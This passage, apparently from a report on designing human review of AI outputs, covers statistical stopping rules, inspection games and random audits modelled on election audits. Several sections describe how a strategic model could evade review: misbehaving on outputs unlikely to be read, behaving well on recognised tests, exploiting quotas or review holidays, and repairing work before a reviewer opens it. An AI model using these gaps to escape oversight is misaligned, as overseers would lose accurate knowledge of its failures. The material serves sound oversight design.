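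Lewis and colleagues fix this by setting a stricter threshold before the search starts. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%, reviewers must find 14 of 14 sampled relevant documents, 45 of 50, or 380 of 457. The first option works because a search with less than 80% recall has at most a 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, chance of having found all 14.

A larger sample often reduces the total work, since a review that must find all 14 sampled documents has to continue until it reaches the one that is hardest to find. In one of the nine test topics, the longest of 100 runs took 14 times as much work with 14 sampled documents as with 30. But sampling relevant documents can take many judgments. If 1% of a model's outputs are bad, finding 14 of them at random takes about 1,400 judgments.

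Some teams search until they find few or no new relevant documents, then sample the unread ones and stop if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they search further and sample again. Lewis and colleagues show that this is also biased. Suppose 2% of the unread documents are relevant and each sample has 100 documents. A single sample has a 13% chance of containing nothing relevant. If the team samples up to five times and the share of relevant documents barely changes in between, it will get such a sample about half the time.

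Recall may also be the wrong target. The methods in Fletcher and Stevenson's *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) stop once the documents read contain enough information for a medical conclusion. This saved a lot of reading, and in most cases the conclusion was consistent with all the evidence. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) similarly weighs the cost of reading against its benefit to the final decision. A team that will block a release after three serious failures can stop once it has found three, even if that is less than 80% of all the serious failures.

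### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Recall can only be measured on a fixed pool of outputs, but a deployed model keeps producing new ones. A team can instead estimate how likely the next output is to show a type of failure that reviewers haven't seen.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next output shows a new failure type is the number of singletons, or failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of outputs reviewed. If reviewers judge 500 random outputs and find nine singletons, the chance is about 9/500, or 1.8%. To see why, imagine that any one of the 500 outputs came last. It would have shown a new failure type only if no other output had the same type, which is true of nine of them. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 but largely credited it to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking the Enigma code, according to *Confidence Intervals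 Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimates to the deployment of machine learning systems, cites Anne Chao's lower bound on the number of unseen types. The bound is the square of the number of types seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If nine types have been seen once and four twice, at least about ten remain unseen, though together they may account for only 1.8% of outputs.

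Small samples can make the estimate far too low. If each output has a 5% chance of showing an unseen type, there is a 36% chance that none will appear in 20 outputs. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a stopping rule based on this estimate alone can stop too early for this reason.

The estimate also fails when one case influences the next. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an example in which every new item immediately repeats at least once. If each is equally likely to appear two or three times in a row, the next item is new about 40% of the time. But the sample never contains more than two singletons, so the estimate approaches zero. A searcher who tries variations of each failure right after finding it creates the same problem, because almost no type remains a singleton.

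*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimate with an anytime-valid upper bound. A bettor bets that the chance of a new failure type is below some value *u*, losing money when a new type appears and gaining a little when none does. The true chance falls as reviewers discover more types and never rises, so the bettor will eventually win. A large win is unlikely, however, until the chance has dropped below *u*, when it is safe to stop. As in the audits above, the method divides the money among bets that start at different times.

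They tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge and a clustering program had found 538 types of failure. Over 3,000 sampled sessions, the true chance of finding a new type fell from about 15% to below 10%. The method needed 3,045 judged sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10%. Using a cheap AI labeller and correcting it with random checks reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed to 896, but the agents then had to complete 8,943 sessions.

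With this method, a team can oversample suspicious tasks if it knows by how much and weights the results accordingly. The method doesn't cover a search that follows unrecorded hunches. The result also depends on what counts as a new type of failure, since finer distinctions make new types more common. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it, which makes the bound relevant to a release decision.

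The bound gives every failure the same weight. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has only a 26% chance of appearing in 3,000 sessions, and a bound of 10% does not rule it out.

### Stopping when another fault isn't worth finding

A team can also stop when further search would cost more than it is worth. *AdaStop*, a method by Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to image classifiers. Labelling the next image is worthwhile as long as *pv* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the image reveals a fault, *v* is the value of finding a fault and *c* is the cost of a label. At $1 per label and $20 per fault, the search should stop when *p* falls to 5%. AdaStop starts with the images the classifier is least certain about, and estimates *p* as the share of faults among the last 20 labels.

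In the main experiment, a classifier made 1,196 errors on 10,000 images. AdaStop found 945 of these errors and missed 251 before stopping at 2,348 labels. Across the main comparisons of datasets and classifiers, it found 65% to 84% of the errors with about 9% to 30% of the labels.

AdaStop stopped too early by the study's own costs, which justify further labelling if it finds at least one fault per 20 labels. With a window of 20 labels, its estimate of the fault rate can fall below 5% only if all 20 are clean, which happens 12% of the time even when one image in ten has a fault. A simpler rule that waited for 50 clean labels in a row used about 940 more labels and found about 133 more faults, or one for every seven extra labels. Waiting for 100 clean labels took another 2,320 labels and found about 104 more faults, slightly too few to be worthwhile.

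When AdaStop picked images at random, it stopped after about 1% of them, having found about 1% of the faults. A run of clean cases can result from either a weak search or a good model, and this rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

The break-even rate also depends on how serious the faults are. If the next fault might cost $2,000 instead of $20, the search should continue until *p* falls to 0.05%, and a window of 20 labels is far too short to estimate a rate that low.

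The rule assumes that new failures become steadily rarer as the search continues. Shen and colleagues confirmed this for their image classifiers, but they note that the assumption may not hold when faults come in clusters or when someone has designed inputs to fool the model. Discoveries can also become more frequent again when a stronger searcher takes over, as in the bug hunt at Effect.

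## How a strategic model could exploit predictable review

The stopping rules described so far assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not people review its outputs. The argument that a strategic model could exploit such a rule has three premises: people review some outputs much less than others, the model has information that distinguishes these outputs from the rest, and it behaves worse on them.

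If all three hold, a sound test can clear a bad model. Suppose people review only one kind of output, which makes up 10% of all outputs. The model fails on 0.1% of these and on 5% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is about 4.5%. A team that reviews 299 outputs of this kind and allows no failures will clear the model 74% of the time. If the team drew the 299 from all outputs, it would clear the model about once in a million reviews. Reviewing only one kind would not distort the result if the model failed equally often on the rest.

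It is almost certain that some outputs get little review, because a stopping rule saves effort by leaving outputs unread.

Whether the model can tell which outputs people will read depends on the design of the review. It might find the review policy in a document, or infer it from the type of task or the size of a change. If an AI judge's score decides which outputs people see, the content of an output largely determines whether a person reads it. Recent models recognise evaluations more often than earlier ones, but predicting which real outputs people will read is a different skill. If outputs were selected at random after they were complete, the model could not predict which ones would be read.

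The premise that the model behaves worse on these outputs is the least settled. It could come about through planning or through training.

### Planning and training

A model that plans could work out that an output is unlikely to be reviewed and change its behaviour as a result. Training can produce the same pattern without this reasoning. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "incentivized" toward a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

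Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to a model's training score, but a reviewer who checks the output subtracts 5. If reviewers check half of the outputs of one kind, the shortcut changes the score by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 on average, so training discourages it. If they check only 5% of another kind, the shortcut changes the score by 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 on average, so training encourages it. The model can learn this pattern just by responding differently to the two kinds of output, even if it has no information about reviewers.

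A habit learned this way follows the review pattern used in training. It persists when the team changes its review schedule after deployment, and a random sample of the neglected outputs would reveal it. A planning model could react to a new review policy as soon as it read about the change, and could behave well on any sample it recognised as a test. A random sample that shows no problems is therefore good evidence against a trained habit but weaker evidence against planning.

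### Where the gaps are

When a team clears a model and stops reviewing it, a period begins in which the model's failures go unrecorded. If the model produces 30,000 outputs a day and its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1% during that period, it produces 270 more bad outputs a day, but the record that justified stopping doesn't change.

Review can also have gaps in the kinds of output it covers. The record looks current because review continues, but reviewers judge few outputs of a particular kind. If they judge only ten of that kind in a month, and 5% of such outputs are bad, there is a 60% chance that they find nothing wrong.

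Review can also fail to reveal a fault because the check is too short, the sample is too small, or the output fools most reviewers. This can be worse than no review, because a stopping rule counts each approval as evidence that the output is good.

### The inspection game

Reviewers could respond by checking more wherever they expect bad behaviour. Economists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector chooses whether to check and the inspected party chooses whether to comply. In the version by Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, a solver model produces answers and an auditor model earns a reward for catching bad ones.

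Let *a* be the probability of an audit and *g* the probability that the solver behaves well. Misbehaving gains the solver *T* (for temptation) but costs it *D* if there is an audit, so behaving well pays if *aD* is greater than *T*. The auditor gains *R* for catching a bad answer, loses *F* for auditing a good one, and pays *K* for every audit. An audit is therefore worth (1 − *g*)*R* − *gF* − *K* on average. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, which requires

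*a* = *T*/*D* and *g* = (*R* − *K*)/(*R* + *F*).

With the earlier numbers, *T* = 1 and *D* = 5, the auditor checks 20% of answers. If *R* = 10, *F* = 2 and *K* = 1, the solver behaves well 75% of the time.

There is no equilibrium in which the solver and the auditor each always do the same thing. If the solver always behaves well, audits find nothing and the auditor stops auditing. Without audits, the solver does better by misbehaving. That makes audits worthwhile again, and the solver goes back to behaving well.

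Doubling the penalty *D* to 10 lowers the audit rate to 10%, and the solver still behaves well 75% of the time. If the audit rate stayed the same, the new penalty would deter the solver completely. Audits would then catch nothing, so the auditor would cut back until misbehaving broke even again. With fewer audits, the share of answers that are both bad and unaudited rises from 20% to 22.5%. To improve behaviour, the designer has to change the auditor's payoffs. For example, if the reward for a catch rises from 10 to 40, the solver behaves well 93% of the time.

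Reviewer error increases the audit rate needed for deterrence. The required rate becomes the formula for *a* divided by the difference between the chance that a reviewer objects to a bad answer and the chance that they object to a good one. If reviewers miss 20% of bad answers and object to 10% of good ones, the difference is 0.7, and the audit rate rises from 20% to about 29%. If a particular bad answer fools 90% of the same reviewers, they object to it no more often than to a good one, so no amount of auditing deters the model from giving it.

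A team that reviews only while the next judgment is worth its cost is in the auditor's position. A long run of good outputs lowers the expected value of another judgment, so the team reviews less, even though its reviews may be the reason the outputs are good. However, the equilibrium rates are a poor forecast. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues note that models that learn gradually may not settle at the equilibrium.

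### Training a solver and an auditor

The researchers also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, to play these roles. The solver wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor then wrote a test meant to expose a bug, or declined to audit.

Under one fixed set of rewards, the solver became more competent and the auditor almost stopped auditing. At a check a little over halfway through training, the auditor declined to audit 99.7% of the time. This matches the behavior the game predicts for the auditor, but the solver did not visibly take advantage of the missing audits. Wrong programs made up 59.8% of its responses at the end of training, compared with about 62% at the start.

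In another run, a controller repeatedly chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently led to good outcomes. Wrong programs fell to 28.6% of responses, 52% lower than in the best run without a controller.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and part of the improvement came from declining more tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs on 56.8% of tasks. A solver trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward gave wrong programs on 84.0%, but it also solved more problems overall. When the researchers forced the first solver to attempt the tasks it had declined, it failed 99% of them, so its refusals were well chosen.

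The experiment also used automatic tests to determine which programs were correct, and most human review has no such tests. It did not examine whether a solver learns to recognise the outputs that nobody will check.

### Fixed and adaptive audits

The solver's best strategy changes if the team commits to an audit rate and keeps to it even when audits find nothing. In the example, at a fixed rate of 21%, the solver loses 0.05 on average by misbehaving, so it always behaves well. The team then has to keep running audits that never catch anything.

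*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this kind of commitment for an agency that pays benefits. Each applicant reports a category, which determines the payment. The agency announces how often it will audit each category and fines anyone it catches misreporting.

In one of their examples, the lower category pays 1, the higher pays 2, and the fine for falsely claiming the higher one is 4. If the agency audits a share *p* of the higher claims, a false claim is worth 2 − 4*p* and an honest lower claim is worth 1. Auditing slightly more than 25% of the higher claims therefore makes everyone honest. A fine of 8 would achieve the same with half as many audits. Das and colleagues prove that heavier penalties never hurt an agency that can commit, because it can reduce its audits in proportion. In the inspection game, which had no such commitment, a heavier penalty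 also halved the audit rate, but a quarter of the answers were still bad.

An adaptive agency sees how many people claim each category before it sets the audit rates. It could threaten, for example, to audit everyone if too many people claim the higher payment. Das and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best adaptive policy does no better than the best fixed rates.

Applicants respond only to the audit rates they end up facing. If an adaptive policy leads to honest reports and a 26% audit rate for higher claims, a fixed rate of 26% for those claims gives every applicant the same reason to be honest. The adaptive agency's threat can rule out worse patterns of reporting, but a fixed rate slightly above the break-even point also rules them out.

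The theorem's assumptions suit a large benefits programme better than the review of one model.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Each applicant is too small to affect the overall pattern of reports | One model produces all the outputs and can shift the pattern that sets the audit rates |
| Penalties rise no faster than payments, in proportion | A claim for twice the payment carries three times the penalty |
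| The agency knows how common each true category is | The team does not know how many outputs are bad |
| An audit always exposes a false report | Reviewers miss faults |
| The agency keeps to the policy it announced | The team cuts back after a run of good outputs |

Das and colleagues list small numbers of agents and imperfect audits as open problems. When an assumption fails, the theorem no longer applies, but adaptive audits aren't necessarily better. They may even be worse when a single model can influence its own audit rate.

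The theorem also covers only rules that adapt to what agents report, such as a model's statement that a change is low-risk. It does not cover rules that adapt to reviewers' verdicts, like the sequential tests in earlier sections. Those tests require fewer judgments when they measure fixed behaviour, which is a different task from deterring bad behaviour.

### Two ways a false report escapes

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that must report a figure to an auditor in each of 12 rounds. European rules that require large online platforms to report every six months inspired the setting. In the rounds it audits, the auditor learns the true figure and flags the report if the gap between the two figures is too large to be sampling error.

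A false report can escape detection in two ways. In a coverage failure, the firm misreports only on rounds without an audit. In a granularity failure, it bases the report on so few cases that the auditor must allow for a large sampling error. For a true share near 50%, the auditor's tolerance is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A five-point overstatement therefore exceeds the tolerance with 1,000 cases but falls within it with 100.

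The table shows the average number of rounds before the auditor caught a firm that overstated its figure by five points. In every row, the firm knew at least the basic audit schedule, which excludes any extra audits.

| Audit policy | Overstates every round | Overstates only between audits | Overstates from small samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Every third round | 2 | Never caught | Never caught |
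| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample size | 2 | Never caught | 2 |
| Two audits, and more after a suspicious gap | 4 | Never caught | Never caught |

The policy in the last row resembles an adaptive stopping rule, since it checks little until something looks wrong. Against the firm that overstated every round, it left half as much misreporting unaudited as the audits every third round did. But the firm that knew the basic schedule reported honestly in those two rounds, so the auditor never added more. This left ten rounds of misreporting unaudited, compared with eight under the audits every third round. An adaptive policy can thus beat a fixed one against a firm that ignores the schedule and lose to it against a firm that uses it. (The adaptive policy also started with half as many audits.)

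The minimum sample size closes the other gap, but it would also flag an honest firm that has few cases to report.

Burnat and Davidson then kept the four randomly chosen rounds private. A firm that overstated in every round was caught in all 30 simulations, as before. A firm that guessed four audit rounds and was honest only in those was also caught in all 30, on average 2.1 rounds later than the first firm. Its chance of guessing all four rounds correctly was only 1 in 495. Guessing also reduced its unaudited misreporting by about a third, because it was honest in some rounds that had no audit.

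These firms follow fixed scripts. They have no payoffs, don't learn, and don't change their behaviour after the auditor catches them. The simulation therefore shows which false reports can go undetected under a given policy, but not how often a firm or a model would attempt them.

### What inspected firms do

Field studies show how organisations respond to inspections they can partly predict. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) examines nursing homes in the United States, where inspections are unannounced but happen about once a year. There, 74% of inspections take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance of an inspection stays low until about week 35 and then rises quickly.

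The researchers measured each home's effort week by week, mainly from payroll records for 2017 to 2019. Effort stays high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors may return to check that the home has corrected its faults. It then drops, and climbs again as the next inspection approaches. In states with shorter inspection cycles, it climbs sooner. Patients' survival follows the same pattern, with no detectable change in how ill they were on admission. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort is associated with 5.4% lower mortality.

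A model fitted to these data suggests that making the timing unpredictable, with no extra inspections, would raise effort as much as 10% more inspections would. Gandhi and colleagues had estimated 12% in the 2025 version of the paper. Effort rises because a moderate risk of inspection every week produces more effort on average than a high risk in a few weeks. Unpredictable timing would also leave the regulator with 2.7% less information about quality in an average week. These results are simulated, so a real policy change could have a larger or smaller effect.

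Food inspections in Los Angeles offer a closer comparison between expected and unexpected visits. Hotels, food courts and grocery stores often contain several food businesses, and when an inspector visits more than one on the same day, the others can prepare once the first inspection begins. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared different inspections of the same business, using 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, when a business was the only one inspected at its site that day than when it was one of several. The effect of surprise is probably larger than these figures, because the first business inspected on a day with several inspections is surprised too.

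Predictable inspections may also make behaviour worse between visits. From May 2020, Maricopa County in Arizona replaced on-site inspections with scheduled video calls at food businesses that served vulnerable people, such as those in hospitals. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, tracked five violations that inspectors could test for in either format. Inspectors found 53% fewer of these by video, relative to earlier levels and to the trend at businesses that still had on-site visits. The decrease disappeared at the next on-site inspection, when inspectors found 28% more violations of all kinds than before the video calls began. This suggests that businesses had prepared for the calls and had also become less careful.

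Air pollution monitoring is an example of inspection on a fully public schedule. Many monitoring sites in the United States measured particles only every sixth day, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. This cost about half as much as daily monitoring. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found that particle pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days.

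The gap was much larger than average when the stakes were high, exceeding 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit. It was almost zero when the county's air had recently been clean. Sites with daily monitoring had no gap, and at other sites the gap disappeared once a monitor was retired. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

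Monitors can also fail to record the evidence. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 environmental monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

In the nursing home and pollution studies, researchers could see the difference only because payroll and satellite data covered the time between inspections. An AI developer that has only its own review records would be unable to see a similar difference between reviewed and unreviewed outputs. Faults that users report may help reveal it.

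### From firms to models

The field studies support the general claim that predictable review can change behaviour. They also show that an organisation can respond to review without knowing the exact schedule. Nursing homes appear to respond to the general risk of an inspection, not to tip-offs about the date. A model might likewise be able to exploit review with only a rough idea of which outputs people read.

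The motive for exploiting predictable inspections applies less readily to models. A nursing home saves wages when it cuts staff between inspections, and a county avoids penalties by keeping its measured pollution low. A model gains nothing comparable from poor work unless training rewarded a shortcut or the model has aims that review would obstruct. Penalties also work differently, because a fine reduces a firm's profit, while rejecting an output after training has ended affects the model's later behaviour only if the model is trained further on the result or receives it as information it acts on.

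The gaps in review that firms exploit may not be the easiest for a model to exploit. A nursing home can count the weeks since its last inspection, but a model that starts each task without memory of earlier ones would have to learn from its instructions or files that review had stopped. It can see what kind of output it has to produce, so it can probably detect differences in review between kinds of output more easily than differences over time.

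We can infer little about models from the sizes of these effects. A gap of 1.6% or 16% is an average over many organisations with different managers, costs and risks. But copies of the same model share the same training, so a tendency to exploit limited review could appear in all of them or in none.

Developers can test this more directly than nursing home regulators can, by giving a model the same task thousands of times and changing only the signs that a person will review the result. If its behaviour changes, the model is responding to those signs. If it doesn't, either the model ignores them or it recognised the comparison as a test and expected someone to read every result.

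## Random minimum review and sampling after outputs are fixed

A strategic model can exploit review only if it can tell, while it is still working, which outputs people are likely to read. A team can remove that information by choosing outputs at random. Under random minimum review, every output has a nonzero chance of being reviewed by a person, however safe it looks and however good the model's record is. When a stopping rule ends the main review, the team continues reviewing at this minimum rate instead of stopping entirely.

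### Why the team doesn't have to trust the model

Once a model has finished the day's outputs and the team has stored them, the model can't change which ones are bad. If the team then reviews each output with a probability of 1%, it counts each bad one it finds as 100, using the inverse-probability weighting described earlier. Each bad output therefore adds 1 to the count on average. The count is right on average whether the model failed at random or put all its bad work into the kind of change that people usually skip.

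This holds only if the model can't predict or influence the draw, the list contains every output, and reviewers judge every selected output and recognise any faults. The team can enforce most of these conditions, but whether reviewers recognise faults depends partly on the model, which may produce faulty work that looks good.

The team should also make a separate random draw for each output. If it instead picks exactly 300 outputs a day as they arrive, a model that learns the quota has been reached can misbehave for the rest of the day without being reviewed. With separate draws, the next output has the same 1% chance of review even if the model has seen every earlier review result.

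### What a 1% minimum catches

If reviewers recognise 80% of faults, a 1% minimum has a 0.8% chance of catching any given bad output and a 1 − 0.992ⁿ chance of catching at least one of *n* bad outputs. The table compares this minimum with a lower and a higher one.

| Bad outputs | 0.2% review | 1% review | 5% review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 100 | 15% | 55% | 98% |
| 500 | 55% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
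| Average number up to the first catch | 625 | 125 | 25 |

These figures depend on the number of bad outputs, not the number of good ones. On average, a model that produces 30 bad outputs a day is caught after about four days, and a model that produces one a day is caught after about four months.

If random review finds no bad outputs, there are therefore unlikely to have been many. If a model produced 373 or more bad outputs, the team would have at most a 5% chance of catching none of them. On a day with 30,000 outputs, 373 is about 1.25% of the total.

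A 1% minimum is a much weaker deterrent. In the inspection game, a 0.8% chance of being caught deters misbehaviour only if the penalty is more than 125 times the gain.

Random review also does little against a single irreversible act. An agent can do serious harm by deleting a company's data or transferring its money away just once, and the team will probably learn of it from the damage. Moving the 1% review to before the act helps little, because 99% of such acts would still go ahead unread.

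The team has to hold every irreversible action until a person approves it. One reviewer who recognises 80% of faults would then stop 80% of the harmful actions, and two such reviewers who err independently would stop 96% if either can block an action. The agent shouldn't decide which actions are irreversible. Withholding the permissions it would need for them is safer, because they then can't happen without a person.

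### Fixing the outputs before the draw

A team that makes the random draw before the model has finished has to keep the result secret, which may be difficult when an agent can read files on the machine that runs the review. If the team waits until the output is fixed, the draw can be public.

A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, can show that an output has stayed the same, because any change to the file produces a different string. The team can hash each output and the log of what the agent did, and store the hashes where the agent can't write. Otherwise an agent could repair a faulty change after it is drawn for review but before the reviewer opens it.

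Georgia's election officials do this with vote counts. In 2024, an official posted the hash of a file containing the counts for every batch of ballots in the state. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* explains that anyone can use the hash to confirm that the published counts are the ones the audit started with.

### Election audits as a working example

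The counts were part of a risk-limiting audit, which checks a reported election result against the paper ballots. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a procedure that has a known minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome and can't turn a correct outcome into a wrong one. The outcome is who won, not the exact count. The risk limit is the largest chance that a wrong outcome survives the audit, so it limits false clearance.

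One common form, the comparison audit, works as follows.

1. The voting system commits to its reading of every ballot or batch of ballots.
2. Auditors check that these readings add up to the reported result.
3. They draw ballots or batches at random and compare the paper with the committed readings.
4. They keep drawing until the evidence confirms the winner within the risk limit, or until they have counted every ballot by hand.

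The guarantee holds whatever makes a count wrong, whether a software bug, a clerical error or a hacked machine, because none of these can influence which ballots the auditors will draw.

In another form, ballot polling, auditors examine randomly drawn paper ballots without comparing them with the machine's readings of those ballots. The best-known version, BRAVO, is a sequential probability ratio test that compares the winner's reported share of the vote with a tie. If that share is 60%, each ballot for the winner multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. With a 5% risk limit, auditors confirm the result once the ratio reaches 20, which takes about 150 ballots on average for a 60% share and about 15,000 for a 51% share.

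Unlike Wald's test, BRAVO has no second threshold for deciding the other way, so sampling can confirm the reported result but never overturn it. If the ballots keep favouring the reported loser, auditors continue to a full hand count, which determines the outcome.

Auditors usually draw many ballots at a time, as a review team might assign a day's outputs together. In an example from *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2021), auditors draw ballots in rounds of 20 and check the ratio only at the end of each round. The ratio crosses the threshold at the 22nd ballot but falls back below it by the end of that round, so the auditors have to continue to the 80th. The ATHENA rules are designed for rounds and need about half as many ballots in the first round for a 90% chance of stopping there. Their risk limit holds only if the auditors set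 the round sizes in advance.

### The same audit with a confidence sequence

Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, replace the yes-or-no test with a confidence sequence. They count a vote for the reported winner, Alice, as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and an invalid ballot as ½. Alice won if the average over all ballots is above ½. After each ballot, auditors calculate a lower bound for this average and confirm Alice's win once the bound exceeds ½.

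If Alice didn't win, the true average is at most ½, so auditors can confirm her win only if the lower bound is above the true average. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. Auditors can therefore keep sampling for extra assurance after confirming the result, without raising the risk. They can also stop sampling at any point and count everything.

The bounds come from bets like those on a model's failure rate, with fair odds that change as fewer ballots remain unread. Suppose there are ten ballots and the hypothesis is that exactly half are for Alice. If the first three are all for Alice, only two of the remaining seven can be under that hypothesis, so the chance that the next one is for her drops from 1/2 to 2/7. The same adjustment would help a team that reviews a large part of a fixed pool of outputs.

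In a simulated audit of the Canadian district of Waterloo, based on its recorded 2019 results, checking about 160 of 63,708 ballots was enough to confirm that the winner beat each of six rivals. The audit used the full risk limit for each comparison. If the reported winner actually lost to one rival, the audit could falsely confirm the win only if that comparison went wrong, and the probability of that is at most the risk limit.

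Review teams can use the same reasoning. In the earlier example with four kinds of code change, making a separate claim about each kind required 437 good outputs per kind. If the team claims only that all four kinds have failure rates below 1%, and makes that claim only when every test passes, 299 good outputs per kind are enough.

### Georgia's audits in practice

On 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterm elections, state employees in Georgia rolled 20 ten-sided dice to generate the random number that started the draw, as WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports. The dice had 10²⁰ possible results, so nobody could have prepared the counts to suit a particular one.

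Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports on an audit of 20 contests with a risk limit of 5%. Officials hand-counted 600 batches with 1,050,204 ballots and made 1,539,171 checks, each of one ballot for one contest. Of these, 99.98% matched the reported results, which leaves roughly 300 discrepancies. To confirm a winner, the audit has to show that errors large enough to change the outcome are implausible. The match rate alone doesn't show this, since 300 discrepancies could matter in a very close contest.

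Auditors have to count more ballots when a contest is close. In the 2020 presidential election, Georgia's machine count put the candidates 0.3% apart. According to VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), this required a full hand count of just over five million ballots, which changed the margin by 496 votes but did not change the winner.

Georgia's officials also can't relax the risk limit when an audit becomes inconvenient. According to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*, the law caps it at 6% in 2026 and at 5% from 2028. Audits take place before the state certifies the result, so an error can be corrected before the wrong candidate takes office. A review team could similarly have someone outside the team set the error limit, and finish the review before a release.

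### What doesn't carry over

A full count of an election's ballots ends the uncertainty because the number of ballots is fixed, whereas a deployed model keeps producing outputs. A team can close the pool of outputs each day or month and audit it, but the result doesn't guarantee anything about the next pool.

People also rarely dispute what a ballot says, but reviewers can miss faults in AI outputs. If they miss 20% of faults, and 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, reviewing every output still leaves about 20 bad ones undetected. A full review is therefore much less reliable here than the full hand count that an election audit uses as a last resort. If every reviewer misses the same kind of fault, neither random selection nor a full review will reveal it.

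Voting software can't rewrite the paper ballots after the vote. Jamroga and colleagues warn that an audit based on untrustworthy records can't reliably show how people voted. A log of an agent's work is also untrustworthy if the agent writes it. The team should have the surrounding software record each command and its result, and should give reviewers that record along with the agent's summary.

An election audit can ignore a few misread ballots because they almost never change who won, but a team that reviews payments or medical advice can't ignore a few bad outputs, since even one can do serious damage.

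### Random or scheduled inspections

The field studies in the previous section suggest that organisations make less effort when they don't expect an inspection. Economic theory supports randomly timed inspections only in some situations.

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) studies an employer who hires a worker for a long project and ends the project if an inspection reveals shirking. The project can also end in a success or a disaster. If the worker's main task is to prevent a disaster, it is best to inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment. If the main task is to achieve a success, inspections at regular intervals are best. The wrong choice can be arbitrarily more expensive than the right one.

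Suppose a worker who shirks has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each week. If the next inspection is exactly ten weeks away, the project lasts that long only 35% of the time, so the worker has little reason to fear it. If each week instead carries a 10% chance of inspection, inspections are just as frequent on average, but one catches the worker before a disaster 47% of the time. Random timing helps because the possibility of an early inspection raises the probability of catching the worker by more than the possibility of a late one lowers it.

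Suppose that honest work has a 10% chance of success each week and shirking has none. By week ten, about 65% of honest workers have succeeded and need no inspection, but no shirker has. Inspecting at a fixed date like this therefore catches shirkers and spares most honest workers, whereas random early inspections would often fall on honest workers.

Preventing harm from a deployed model is closer to the disaster case, which favours random review. Ball and Knoepfle also find that if shirking often leaves no evidence, inspections should be further apart, since a second one soon after the first will probably give the same result. When inspections are very imprecise, a regular schedule is best even for preventing disasters. These findings matter less for AI outputs because reviewers can judge a new output each time, and it may contain a fault that the last one did not.

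Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, ask the same question about a regulator and a firm whose quality changes over time. The firm cares about its reputation, which depends on the results of inspections. If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm, the best policy is again a constant chance of inspection. The firm needs enough reason to make an effort at every moment, and a varying chance would give it too little at some times and more than necessary at others.

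If the regulator mainly wants to learn the firm's quality, scheduled inspections are best. Just after an inspection, the regulator already has a good idea of the quality, so it learns more from the next one by waiting until the quality may have changed.

When both aims matter, the best policy gives each firm a "holiday" after an inspection, a fixed period without further inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms and moves the rest into a group that faces a constant chance of inspection. A holiday is reasonable for firms because quality persists, so a firm that neglects quality during the holiday may still have low quality at the next inspection. But a model can behave badly on one output and well on the next, so a strategic model could exploit a holiday from review.

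Both theories also assume that the inspected party responds to penalties or reputation. A model may do so only if it has been trained to, so the results are more useful for designing review during training than after it.

### When to reopen review

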